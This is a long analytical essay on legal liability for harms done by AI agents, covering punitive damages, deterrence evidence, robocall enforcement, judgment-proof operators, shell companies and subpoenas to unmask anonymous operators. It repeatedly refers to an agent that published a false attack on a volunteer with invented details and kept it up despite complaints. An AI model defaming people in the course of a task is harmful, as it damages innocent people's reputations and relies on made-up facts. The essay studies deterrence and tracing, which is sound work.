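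American law tightly limits punitive damages. Courts may award them only if the defendant's conduct was morally reprehensible or intentional. Calandrillo (2012) criticizes this requirement, arguing that deterrence can require punitive damages for ordinary conduct too if the defendant has escaped liability before. Defamation law is stricter still. In *Gertz* (1974), the Supreme Court barred punitive damages without proof of actual malice, a limit it later confined to matters of public concern. An operator who carelessly let an agent publish something false about a public controversy will therefore usually owe only compensation for the harm, though courts can impose punitive damages on an operator who ordered the agent to smear someone.

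The Constitution also limits the size of the award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A total award of ten times the harm is just within this limit, because the punitive part is nine times the compensation. At a = 5%, the punitive part would have to be nineteen times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not in the case, although those people are the main reason for having a multiplier.

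Courts make exceptions for small harms. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each of two guests bitten by bedbugs in a Chicago motel, in addition to $5,000 each in compensation. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that a wrongdoer who is caught only half the time should pay twice as much when caught. But the motel knew about the bedbugs when it rented out the rooms, so the case offers little support for punishing an operator who merely failed to monitor an agent.

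### Certainty and severity of punishment

The multiplier treats a 10% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100,000. Someone who dislikes risk would fear the gamble more. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts believed the chance of punishment affected criminals more than its size. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much more consistent evidence that likely capture deters crime than that long sentences do.

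Some of the best evidence on the severity of punishment comes from Florida, where young offenders begin to face adult sentences at 18. David Lee and Justin McCrary's *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2017) found that offending fell by only about 2% at that birthday. Very large increases in severity can deter more. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007) examined the California law under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years to life. The study compared people with two such convictions to people who had also been tried twice for serious offences but were convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. The threat of a third strike cut felony arrests by 17–20%.

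*Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, is a well-known study of whether a greater certainty of being caught deters crime. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police guards at all the city's Jewish institutions, whose locations had nothing to do with car theft. Car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks but did not fall one or two blocks away.

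Certain punishment does not always deter so well. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave probationers a short spell in jail every time they broke a rule, instead of an occasional long one. In a randomized trial with 493 people, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009) found that 21% of those in HOPE were arrested for a new crime within a year, against 47% of those on ordinary probation. When Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) tested the approach on more than 1,500 people in four other states, they found no significant difference in arrests.

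These studies concern crime and jail, and many of the people in them were young and impulsive. An operator setting up an agent has weeks to think, and risks money. Lana Friesen's *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012) reports a laboratory experiment closer to that situation. Participants chose whether to obey a rule or risk a fine, and raising the fine deterred them more than an equivalent increase in the chance of paying it. The crime research is therefore a weaker objection to multipliers than people often suppose. A further drawback of lawsuits is that any damages come years after the operator decided not to read the posts.

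### Why cheap agents lower the chance of liability

Automation has made some kinds of harm very cheap. According to the US Federal Communications Commission's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), a domestic long-distance call cost 25 to 50 cents a minute fifty years ago, while wholesale calls to American mobile phones now cost less than a penny a minute from almost anywhere in the world. AI has made content cheap to produce too. Once an agent is running, its operator pays very little more for it to write another 1,100-word attack on a stranger.

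The victim's costs have not fallen in the same way. Suppose that finding and suing an operator costs $40,000, which American victims generally cannot recover even if they win, and that six in ten suits succeed. Someone who has suffered $100,000 of harm has reason to sue, because they can expect to win $60,000 on average, but someone who has suffered $20,000 of harm can expect only $12,000, which is less than the cost of suing. For harms of that size a is zero, even if everyone knows who the operator is. Agents could therefore do $20,000 of harm to each of fifty people, or $1 million in total, without it being worthwhile for any one of them to sue.

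The value of a also depends on how many cases lawyers, investigators and judges can handle. If they can pursue 1,000 successful cases a year and agents cause 5,000 harms, a is 20%, just enough for review to break even. If harms rise to 50,000 and capacity stays the same, a falls to 2%. As a falls, more operators may skip review, which would cause more harm and reduce a again.

Capacity will not stay the same. More lawyers will take such cases if the cases are profitable, and AI can help victims draft complaints and search for clues to an operator's identity. But it can also help defendants, and it doesn't give judges more hours in court. So a will most likely fall as harms multiply, but by less than this arithmetic implies.

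### One operator with many agents

Running many agents might also make an operator easier to identify. Each agent leaves its own accounts, payments and writing habits for investigators to compare, and each new victim has a reason to look for the operator. If each harm gave victims an independent 10% chance of identifying the operator, twenty harms would give them an 88% chance of at least one identification. Other victims could then sue too if they could link the agents that harmed them to the same person, and all the victims could share the cost of the search.

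The calculation assumes that each harm gives investigators an independent 10% chance of identifying the operator. But the 10% may mean that one operator in ten is sloppy and the other nine hide well. In that case, investigators who cannot identify an operator after the first harm are unlikely to do so after the twentieth. An operator can also give each agent separate accounts, so that exposing one does not expose the rest. Still, operators who do more have more chances to make mistakes, so scale probably helps investigators somewhat.

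The largest illegal robocall operation the FCC had ever investigated fits this view. According to the FCC (2023), it placed more than five billion calls in three months of 2021, displaying over a million different caller ID numbers to disguise their origin. Investigators nonetheless identified the companies and people behind the operation, which was large enough to be worth a regulator's time.

None of this helps when the harm comes from thousands of hobbyists who each run one badly supervised agent, because no single hobbyist does enough damage to attract an investigation.

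### Fines and call tracing in the robocall industry

Robocalls are automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice, and US law bans most of them unless the recipient has consented. Like harmful posts by agents, they are cheap to produce in large numbers and hard to trace. The government has been trying to deter them for over twenty years.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has collected very little of the money it has demanded from robocallers. *The FCC Has Fined Robocallers $208 Million. It's Collected $6,790*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Fox News in 2019, covers penalties since 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces telemarketing rules, had done better, collecting $121 million, or about 8%, of the $1.5 billion it had won or sought since 2004.

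The FCC reported that in 2024, the latest year with official figures, it imposed one fine under the robocall laws, of $6 million, and that neither it nor the Justice Department collected anything. Commsrisk, a telecoms trade site, found in an earlier FCC report that the Justice Department had also collected nothing in 2022 or in the first eleven months of 2023. The FCC cannot sue to collect its own fines, so it has to refer them to the Justice Department. The department actively pursued two of nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026).

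The same publication says the department "recovered" a $9.9 million penalty from an Idaho resident in 2024, which conflicts with the FCC's figure of zero. The department may have won a judgment for that amount without collecting it. The FTC's total has grown to nearly $400 million, from 173 lawsuits since 2003, according to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025).

The government had identified everyone it fined, so the unpaid fines are mostly evidence of how hard it is to collect. For example, in 2024 the FCC fined Steve Kramer, who had paid someone $150 for a fake recording of President Biden's voice and used it in calls discouraging people from voting in New Hampshire. The FCC knew who he was but still had to refer the unpaid fine to the Justice Department. Within seven months of the calls, Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried them, had agreed to pay $1 million.

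The number of cases is better evidence of a. The FTC received about 133,000 robocall complaints a month in the 2025 fiscal year but has averaged about eight lawsuits a year since 2003. One lawsuit can cover millions of calls, so a caller's risk is higher than this comparison suggests, but it is still low. Private victims can also sue, for at least $500 per illegal call, and they tend to choose defendants they can find. Kevin Rupy, a telecoms lawyer, complained to Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026) that these suits burden legitimate businesses while scammers ignore the law. Businesses have an obvious interest in that argument, but the pattern he describes is what we would expect if a is high for known companies and close to zero for everyone else.

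Tracing illegal robocallers has improved much more than collecting money from them. A call may pass through several phone companies, and investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each. Now the Industry Traceback Group, which the phone companies run, asks the company that delivered the call which company passed it on, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the source. Since January 2024, each company has had to answer within 24 hours. Bercu (2025) said in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu* that finding a caller used to take months and now often takes hours. Bercu heads the group, but its published figures support the claim that it can trace calls routinely. In 2024 it carried out 3,606 traces of suspected illegal robocalls, through an average of about five companies each (Industry Traceback Group, 2025).

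In 69% of the completed traces, the phone company at the source warned the caller or cut them off, down from 84% in 2023. Losing a phone line is a much smaller penalty than paying for the harm, and a caller can sign up with another company. In 2024, the group came across 275 phone companies for the first time.

Both Bercu and Rupy say that enforcement works. Bercu told the Senate that police raids on Indian call centres in 2016 cut calls impersonating the US tax authority by 85%. Calls selling health insurance illegally fell by 60% after FTC action in 2019. But these figures do not show how much of each drop came from deterrence and how much from stopping the people responsible. Earlier lawsuits did not deter two central figures in the five-billion-call operation, who carried on despite lifetime bans from telemarketing. The operation's calls fell by 99% after the FCC ordered phone companies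 in 2022 to stop carrying them. The $300 million fine came a year later, when the calls had almost stopped.

Scam robocalls were about half as common in mid-2025 as at their peak in March 2021, but losses to scams had reached a record. Criminals were making fewer, better-targeted calls, and Bercu described them as "undeterred by regulatory fines". Complaints to the FTC fell from more than 375,000 a month in 2017 to about 92,000 in 2024, then rose by almost half the following year.

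Rupy also describes criminals who have found new ways to hide. Some hack into ordinary businesses' phone systems, and others use SIM boxes, which make one large operation look like thousands of separate mobile phones. SIM boxes seem to cost more than the methods they replaced, and whoever runs them usually has to be in the United States, where the police can reach them. Tracing has thus made hiding more expensive and riskier, though not impossible. A professional fraudster can absorb the extra expense, but a hobbyist who skips review to save $300 a year would not pay much to stay hidden, so better tracing should change the hobbyist's behaviour more.

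## Operators who cannot pay

Better tracing will change a hobbyist's behaviour only if the hobbyist has something to lose. A court can order an operator to pay $100,000, but the victim cannot collect more than the operator has. Someone is judgment-proof if their reachable assets are worth less than the damages a court would award. This is a matter of degree, since an operator with $20,000 can pay a $10,000 judgment in full but only a fifth of a $100,000 one.

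### How limited assets reduce care

The standard analysis comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let y stand for what the injurer owns. If the harm h is greater than y, the injurer loses y and no more, however large the judgment. Someone with $30,000 therefore faces the same penalty for causing $100,000 of harm as for causing $30,000. Under strict liability, this person minimizes

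x + p(x)y

instead of x + p(x)h, and so stops spending on care too soon. Shavell proves that people with very few assets take no care at all, and that above a certain point care rises with assets.

In the running example, review costs $300 and cuts the yearly chance of harm from 2% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, review saves an operator who cannot pay in full an average of 1.5% of their assets a year. That is $300 for someone with $20,000, so anyone with less will skip it. Under negligence, an operator who reviews owes nothing, so review saves them the full 2%, and $15,000 in assets is enough to make it worthwhile. For this reason, Shavell finds that negligence does better than strict liability when injurers have little money, a point he credits to an earlier article by Summers (1983). An operator with $10,000 would save only $150 under strict liability or $200 under negligence, and so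 would not review under either rule.

Operators with few assets also run agents that do more expected harm than they are worth. The agent in the earlier example is worth $600 a year to its operator and, without review, does $2,000 of expected harm a year. An operator with $10,000 expects to pay only $200 of that and so gains $400 a year, while society as a whole loses $1,400. Shavell gives the similar example of an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage because the company has only $100 million to lose.

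Cheap agents make this worse. An operator with few assets can lose them only once, so the more agents they run, the less reason they have to review each one. Suppose the operator with $10,000 runs a hundred unreviewed agents, which together do $200,000 of expected harm a year. There is an 87% chance that at least one of them defames someone, so the operator expects to lose about $8,700. Reviewing all hundred would cost $30,000 and reduce that expected loss by about $4,700, or $47 per agent. If the operator ran only one agent, reviewing it would reduce their expected loss by $150.

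### How insolvency differs from anonymity

Anonymity lowers the probability that an operator is held liable, while insolvency caps what the operator can pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the two have the same effect in Shavell's model when the probability of being held liable, a, equals the operator's assets divided by the harm, y/h. If the harm is $100,000, an operator with $10,000 who is always held liable takes as much care as a rich operator who is held liable one time in ten, because reviewing saves each of them $150.

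An operator may be both hard to find and short of money. The table shows how much review saves such an operator each year under strict liability, when damages equal the $100,000 harm. Review costs $300.

| Operator's reachable assets | a = 100% | a = 50% | a = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | $1,500 | $750 | $150 |
| $50,000 | $750 | $375 | $75 |
| $20,000 | $300 | $150 | $30 |
| $10,000 | $150 | $75 | $15 |

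An operator with $10,000 and a 10% chance of being held liable saves only $15. A damages multiplier does not change this amount, because the operator loses $10,000 whether the court awards $100,000 or $1 million.

The equivalence does not hold when care makes the harm smaller instead of less likely. Suppose that for $200 a year an operator can read complaints every day and take down false posts quickly, and that this cuts the harm from a defamatory post from $100,000 to $30,000. With a 2% chance of such a post each year, reading complaints prevents $1,400 of expected harm. A rich operator with a 30% chance of being held liable saves $420 in expected damages, and so reads them. An operator who is certain to be held liable but has only $30,000 loses everything whether the harm is $30,000 or $100,000, so reading complaints saves them nothing. The savings cover the $200 cost only for operators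 with at least $40,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that operators below the threshold take none of this kind of care, while those above it take the ideal amount.

Once an agent's harmful post has done as much damage as the operator can pay for, leaving it up costs the operator nothing more. Liability may therefore give an operator with few assets some reason to prevent such a post but, by then, none to remove it.

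A second difference arises when operators pay for care out of the same money that a victim would later collect, because the victim then in effect pays part of the cost. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) shows that injurers with limited assets may then take too much care. Anonymity always reduces care, so it can bring such an operator closer to the ideal level. This effect is mostly unimportant for AI agents. If the operator in the example paid someone $300 to do the review, it would lower the assets needed only from $20,000 to $19,900, because the agent so rarely defames anyone. If the operator did the review personally, they would spend time instead of money and the effect would disappear.

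*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) considers injurers who can take one measure to make an accident less likely and another to make it less harmful. Those with limited assets may spend too much on the first and nothing on the second. For example, an operator with few assets might write careful instructions for an agent and then ignore every complaint about it.

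Negligence also loses much of its advantage here if courts excuse careless operators for the posts that a reviewer would have missed. Review then saves an operator 1.5% of its assets instead of 2%, so the assets needed to make review worthwhile rise from $15,000 back to $20,000. This defence does not help an operator who ignored complaints, because prompt removal would have prevented $70,000 of the harm, which is still more than most such operators have. Under negligence, reading complaints is worth the cost for anyone with at least $10,000, with or without this defence.

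### When a lawsuit is not worth bringing

The analysis so far has assumed that the victim always sues and collects whatever the operator has. But a victim who knows that the operator has little will often not sue, and Miceli and Segerson show that injurers whose assets are below the cost of litigation take no care.

On the earlier figures, finding and suing an operator costs $40,000, and six in ten suits succeed. A victim who cares only about money should therefore sue only if the operator has more than about $67,000 in collectible assets. An operator with $50,000 has enough at stake to make review worthwhile in Shavell's model, but if no victim will sue for that amount, the operator can ignore the risk. Low assets thus reduce the probability of being held liable as well as the amount at stake. The operator's own legal bills raise the threshold for suing further, because the victim can't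 collect money already spent on a defence.

Lawyers' fees in the United States also discourage suits against defendants who cannot pay. According to *The Judgment-Proof Society* (Gilles, 2006), many lawyers for injured people work for a third of whatever they recover, so a case has to be worth at least three times what it costs them. Gilles quotes one lawyer who said "I need collectibility first," ranking the defendant's ability to pay above liability and damages, the other two factors the lawyer was taught to consider.

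Defamation may be a partial exception. Gilles notes that people sometimes pay for a lawsuit to clear their name, perhaps fairly commonly in defamation cases. Shambaugh might have valued a court's finding that the agent's claims were false even if the operator had been penniless. But a victim would still need $40,000 for the lawsuit, which an unpaid volunteer is less likely to have than a celebrity.

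### Property that victims cannot take

Gilles argues that most Americans are judgment-proof mainly because the law protects their income and property from creditors. Federal law protects at least 75% of most people's wages from a creditor who has won a judgment. The creditor cannot take social security payments, or most pension savings until the owner draws them. Many states protect pension payments even after that. In 1996, nearly half the states protected at least $50,000 of the value of a family's home, and seven protected all of it.

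O. J. Simpson is the best-known example of a defendant who kept a pension despite a large judgment. In 1997 a civil jury found that he had killed two people and awarded $33.5 million against him. His pension funds of $4.1 million were exempt from collection, and from 2002 they paid him about $300,000 a year. Since the victims' families could not reach that money, an operator whose agent wrote a false blog post has little reason to fear losing their pension.

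Many operators will have little to take. In 2002, the median American household headed by someone under 35 had a net worth of about $12,000, including protected property. Households have since grown richer, but that was well short of the $20,000 needed in the example. Operators also have time to protect what they own, because a victim usually cannot freeze a defendant's property until after winning the case, which may take years. Meanwhile, a homeowner can borrow against the unprotected part of the home's value and use the money to pay off credit cards, and the new lender then ranks ahead of the victim.

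Gilles cites an actuarial firm's estimate that claims against individuals cost $84 billion in 2003, of which the defendants themselves paid only 2%. Insurers paid nearly all the rest, but they usually do not cover intentional wrongs.

Legislators could weaken these protections. The US government can seize part of a student-loan defaulter's wages, tax refunds and social security payments without going to court, and ordinary bankruptcy rarely cancels the debt. Under similar rules, an operator with a steady job and no savings would have a lot to lose. Legislators have chosen to protect debtors from destitution, and many people would object to taking a family's home over a blog post. But deducting a few hundred dollars a month from a well-paid programmer's wages would leave them far from destitute and still make review worthwhile.

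Deterrence also depends on what operators believe they could lose. Someone who has never heard of a homestead exemption may fear losing their house even in a state that fully protects it. Gilles points out that homeowners commonly buy liability insurance despite these protections, which suggests that some fear of personal liability remains.

### Companies with nothing to lose

Businesses can deliberately make themselves judgment-proof. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) describes how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s. An owner's most valuable asset was the medallion, a city licence worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed heavily against their medallions so that lenders had first claim on them, and large fleets split into companies that each held two or three. Thomas Armstrong, who was injured by a cab, was awarded a million dollars but collected only $10,000.

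Splitting a fleet among several companies protects its owner because shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man owned ten taxi companies with two cabs each. New York's highest court held that the companies' lack of money was not enough reason to make him pay personally.

In an example from Che and Spier, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn $200 from it. Extra care costs $18 and cuts the chance of a $1,000 accident from 20% to 10%. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the entrepreneur still has $200 to lose, so care saves them $20 on average, more than it costs. But the entrepreneur can also borrow $200 against the future earnings and spend or hide the money, which leaves them with nothing to lose and no reason to take care.

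Secured borrowing is therefore harmful only when it exceeds what the business needs. If accident victims ranked ahead of the lender, the lender would charge more interest to cover the risk. The entrepreneur would then have only $167 to lose, so taking care would save them $16.70, less than the $18 it costs. Che and Spier propose ranking lenders ahead of victims up to the amount the business needs, and behind them for anything more.

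A business that runs AI agents can become judgment-proof more easily than a taxi company. It needs no medallion, only a rented server and an account with a model company, and its owner can withdraw the profits every month, so there may never be anything for a victim to seize. The business could also put each agent in a separate company. The paperwork for a hundred companies would once have been a serious obstacle, but AI agents do this kind of work well.

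However, a company protects its owners only from the company's debts, and people remain liable for wrongs they commit themselves. If someone writes an agent's character file and neglects to read its posts, the victim can sue them for their own carelessness, even if they have set up a company. A shell company gives much more protection to an investor, or to a parent company whose subsidiary runs the agents.

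In the 1990s, some scholars expected firms throughout the economy to make themselves judgment-proof by arranging their assets so that courts could not make them pay damages. LoPucki (1996) argued in *The Death of Liability* that firms could profit without exposing their assets to liability. Computers had made it cheap to keep the records needed to separate a firm's wealth from its risky activities. LoPucki predicted that competition would push even the largest firms to do this, until no firm had much to lose from being sued.

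White disputed this account of American business in *Corporate judgment proofing*. Another critic, Schwarcz (1999), argued that a firm that sells its future income for cash has only swapped one asset for another, since victims can take the cash as long as it stays in the firm. Che and Spier replied that the firm can pay the cash out to shareholders first. LoPucki's prediction has so far failed for the largest companies, which still pay large judgments. Johnson & Johnson tried three times to move lawsuits over its talcum powder into a subsidiary's bankruptcy, and courts rejected every attempt. But LoPucki also thought that most individuals and businesses were already judgment-proof or could become so before a court ruled against them. Gilles's evidence largely supports this claim for individuals.

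### Evidence from polluting companies

If Shavell is right, firms should take less care when less of their money is at risk. Comparing firms is a poor test of this, because careless firms may be more likely to protect their assets. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) avoids this problem by using *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a Supreme Court decision on when a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. Before the decision, some federal appeals courts had made parents pay fairly readily, while others had protected them. The Supreme Court extended strong protection to the whole country, so parents in regions where courts had readily made them pay gained the protection that parents elsewhere already had.

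Akey and Appel found that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5–9% relative to the others. These subsidiaries invested less in reducing pollution, and there was no sign that higher production explained the increase. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries in weaker financial health. The theory predicts this, because a subsidiary that can pay for its own clean-up has as much reason to take care as before.

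This is good evidence that limited liability reduces care. The effect is modest, but these factories also answered to environmental regulators, and many had parent companies with reputations to protect. Someone running an AI agent at home has neither, so more of the care they take may depend on liability. But factory managers take legal advice and respond to court decisions that a hobbyist will never hear of.

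A later ruling, against Apex Oil in 2008, had the opposite effect by making it harder for companies to escape some clean-up obligations through bankruptcy. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that pollution then fell among companies that released the relevant chemicals and were close to bankruptcy. The ruling exposed these companies' lenders to losses, which gave the lenders a reason to press for cleaner operations.

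Firms may also respond to liability by moving dangerous work to companies with few assets. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied diseases that appear decades after workers were exposed to a hazard. It linked the growth in liability for such diseases in the early 1970s to the entry of small companies into risky industries. It estimated that the number of small corporations rose by about 20% between 1967 and 1980 as large firms shed hazardous tasks.

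That estimate is less convincing than Akey and Appel's, because much else changed for risky industries in those years, including the start of federal workplace safety inspections. Other studies reach different conclusions. Che and Spier cite Brooks (2002), who found that oil companies facing greater liability for spills took more of the work in-house, perhaps to control it better. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states with different pollution laws. It finds that strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe, and that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, though their number did not necessarily grow.

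Firms could contract out agent work far more easily than chemical work. A company that wanted aggressive online marketing could hire a one-person business to run the agents. Clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods, so the victim might be able to sue only the contractor, who might have too few assets to pay damages.

### Sanctions that work on people without money

A judge can order an operator to take down a post and jail them for contempt if they refuse, which gives even an operator who cannot pay damages a reason to remove it. But American judges are wary of restricting speech, and many will ban a statement only after a court has found it false. By then the post may have been online for a year or more. Such an order limits the harm from one post but does little to make operators careful beforehand.

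Courts can also take part of a person's future wages. Gilles estimated that an average full-time worker in 2003 would have lost about $125 a week, or roughly $6,000 a year. Over ten years, that is far more than the $20,000 needed to make review worthwhile. However, Texas does not allow ordinary creditors to take wages, and collecting from the earnings of self-employed workers is hard anywhere.

Bankruptcy is a bigger obstacle. Under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a person gives up whatever property the law doesn't protect, and the court cancels most of their debts, usually including damages for carelessness. They keep everything they earn afterwards. An operator who owes $100,000 for failing to read an agent's posts can therefore hand over a few thousand dollars and owe nothing more. Gilles notes that the threat of bankruptcy alone persuades many victims to settle for less or not to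 sue.

Chapter 7 bankruptcy does not cancel debts for "willful and malicious injury". In *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998), the Supreme Court held that this exception covers only debtors who intended the injury itself, so recklessness is not enough. In that case, a patient lost her leg because of a doctor's poor treatment. The doctor had chosen the treatment deliberately but had not meant to injure her, so bankruptcy cancelled the debt.

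This affects careless and malicious operators very differently. Suppose each has $10,000 in savings and a job from which a creditor could take $6,000 a year. The careless operator can lose the savings and then clear the rest of the debt. The malicious one could lose the savings and another $60,000 over the next decade. They might do better under Chapter 13, which Gilles describes as offering a potentially wider discharge after three to five years of payments. Still, the malicious operator usually has much more to lose than their savings. If the Rathbun operator's own account is true, they would probably count as careless for the original attack. The victim could argue that leaving the post up after the complaints was deliberate, but he would have to show that the operator wanted to hurt him and had not merely lost interest.

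Shavell suggests that the threat of prison may deter people who have no money to lose, although prison is expensive for society. But laws against stalking, harassment and hacking generally require some kind of intent, so they can apply to someone who deliberately uses an agent to target another person, but rarely to someone who forgot to check on their agent.

For a careless operator with few assets, the most serious penalty may be public embarrassment. A programmer known for letting an agent smear a volunteer could find it harder to get a job or have contributions accepted by other projects, and bankruptcy would not repair that reputation. The embarrassment also comes quickly and without legal fees for the victim, though an online crowd may punish a small mistake far too harshly or blame the wrong person. Fear of embarrassment may be one reason the Rathbun operator stayed anonymous.

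## Tracing an agent to the person who runs it

American courts let a victim sue an anonymous operator, usually under the name "John Doe", and then use the court's powers to find out who the operator is. Lawyers developed the procedure for suits over posts on 1990s message boards, but it applies equally to someone whose agent publishes through an account.

### From a username to a name

The victim begins by filing a complaint against John Doe that sets out the false statements. Parties to a federal lawsuit normally have to confer before either can demand evidence. Nobody can confer with an unknown person, so the victim asks the judge for permission to start early. The victim then sends a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, to the platform where the post appeared. The platform usually has an email address for the account and a record of the internet protocol (IP) addresses used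 to log in to it, with times. An IP address is a number that an internet provider assigns to a customer's connection. The victim looks up which provider controls the number and sends that provider a second subpoena, asking which customer was using it at the time. If the provider names someone, the victim replaces John Doe with that name in the complaint and serves the court papers.

The law firm Skadden (2015) wrote that a person criticized online can often identify an anonymous critic just by filing a John Doe suit and issuing a subpoena. Many providers warn the customer before complying, which gives the customer a chance to hire a lawyer and oppose the subpoena anonymously.

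The first subpoena over the MJ Rathbun attack would have gone to GitHub, where the agent had its account. The operator had kept their personal data away from the agent, but GitHub would probably have had an email address and login records. Those might have led to a home internet connection or to a company that rented out the virtual machine.

The customer the provider names may be the wrong person. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced an illegal download to Thomas Gonzales's internet connection, which residents and visitors could use at the care home he ran. The Ninth Circuit held that paying for the connection was not enough to make him liable. An operator who lives with other people could similarly argue that one of them ran the agent, although few households contain two people who run AI agents.

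Victims can also lose their claims through delay. Internet providers keep records of who had which IP address for a limited time, often less than a year or two. Many states give people only a year to sue for defamation, and in many federal courts suing "John Doe" does not extend that deadline, so a victim who learns the operator's name after the year ends may be too late.

As a rough guide, a lawyer might handle two unopposed subpoenas in a few months for several thousand dollars. If John Doe or the platform objects, the cost can reach tens of thousands, and the dispute can last a year or more before anyone argues the defamation claim.

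Nobody appears to have counted how often victims learn an anonymous defendant's name. Published court decisions are a poor guide because they come mostly from contested cases. When a provider answers a subpoena without a dispute, no decision is published. Copyright suits give some idea of what is possible when judges put few obstacles in the way. Strike 3 Holdings, which makes pornographic films, has filed thousands of lawsuits against unnamed internet customers, which would make little sense if providers could rarely identify them.

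### What a victim must show before a court reveals the name

Judges make it harder for defamation plaintiffs to identify anonymous defendants because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, but they did not always do so. In 2001, Bischof's *Through accusations of defamation, companies are starting to unmask anonymous online critics* reported that courts across the country were making providers reveal their users, usually without testing the underlying claim. Lidsky's *Anonymity in Cyberspace* traces how judges built protections for anonymous speakers over the following decade. The tests that other courts most often borrow come from two state cases.

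*Dendrite v. Doe* (2001) came from New Jersey. According to EFF's Internet Law Treatise's *Dendrite Int'l, Inc. v. Doe No. 3*, a software company sued four people over critical comments on a Yahoo message board and sought their names. The appeals court set out what a plaintiff must do before a judge will order disclosure:

1. Try to notify the anonymous poster, for instance with a message on the same board, and allow time for a reply.
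2. Identify the exact statements that are supposed to be unlawful.
3. Produce evidence for each element of the claim.
4. Persuade the judge that the strength of the case and the need for the name outweigh the poster's right to speak anonymously.

Dendrite failed at the third step because it had no evidence that the comments had harmed it, as the Digital Media Law Project explains.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a Delaware town councilman, Patrick Cahill, sued anonymous posters who had mocked him on a news blog. The blog's owner supplied the IP addresses, one of which led to the cable company Comcast. Comcast notified its customer, who went to court to stay anonymous. The trial judge ordered disclosure after asking only whether Cahill was suing in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that order because it found that the good-faith test protected anonymous speech too little. It required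 Cahill to produce enough evidence on each element of his claim to survive a motion for summary judgment, which is a request to end a case without a trial because the other side has too little proof. The court then dismissed the case because no reasonable person could have read the posts as anything but opinion, according to internetcases' *Delaware decision defines standards for protecting anonymous Internet speech*. The ruling came in October 2005, eleven months after Cahill sued, and denied him the poster's name.

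The Delaware test has no final balancing step, which makes it slightly easier to pass. It also requires evidence only on matters within the plaintiff's control, as the Digital Media Law Project notes. This helps public figures such as senators, who must prove actual malice to win but cannot show what an operator knew or suspected until they learn who the operator is. Under *Cahill*, they can get the name without that evidence, though they may later lose the case for lack of it.

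The duty to notify the poster is rarely an obstacle. The *Cahill* court said it "imposes very little burden on a defamation plaintiff", and Skadden's *Trends In Protection Of Anonymous Online* (2018) found that a message posted on the website can be enough. But when an agent handles all the comments on its own blog, a message posted there may never reach a human.

Shambaugh would have had a reasonable chance under either test, since he had some evidence of harm and could probably have disproved the invented details. Because AI models tend to invent facts, victims can more easily unmask an agent's operator than they can unmask a person who only insults them.

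Operators get less protection for their anonymity when an agent breaks into a computer system. In *Warren Hospital v. John Does*, hackers broke into a New Jersey hospital's internal network and sent defamatory messages to its staff. Appeals judge Fisher held that the trial court had been wrong to shield the hackers by applying *Dendrite* strictly. *New Jersey Appellate Division Issues Key Decision*, by the law firm Herrick, contrasts such conduct with merely posting comments on a public site.

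English courts can obtain the same information through a Norwich Pharmacal order, which makes an innocent third party that got mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing say who the wrongdoer was. The order is named after a 1973 case in which a drug company wanted customs officials to identify the importers who were infringing its patent. The applicant has to show a good arguable case that somebody wronged them, that they need the order to take action, and that the third party is likely to have the information. They usually pay the third party's costs. Even then, the judge may refuse. When Sheffield Wednesday football club tried to identify fans who had criticised its directors online in 2007, the judge ordered disclosure for the serious allegations but not for posts that were little more than abuse or jokes.

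Most large platforms and model companies are American, so an English order may be hard to enforce against them. A federal statute lets American courts order disclosure for use in a foreign lawsuit, but an English victim who uses it may end up paying lawyers in both countries.

### Why an agent adds a step

A subpoena to a platform works if the agent used an account that leads back to its operator. Otherwise, the best records may belong to the company whose AI model the agent was using, which has an account for the operator and usually payment details. But the victim doesn't know which company that is, and the company doesn't know that one of its customers has harmed anybody.

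In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe the tracing problem as a gap between what the victim sees and what the model company sees. The victim sees what the agent does, such as a post, a phone call or a burst of traffic. The model company sees the text going in and out of its model but not what the agent then does with the output. Neither can link an act to an account on its own. Chocron and colleagues point out that human attackers pose a similar problem and that ordinary investigation can solve individual cases, but they worry that it takes too long to repeat for thousands of incidents.

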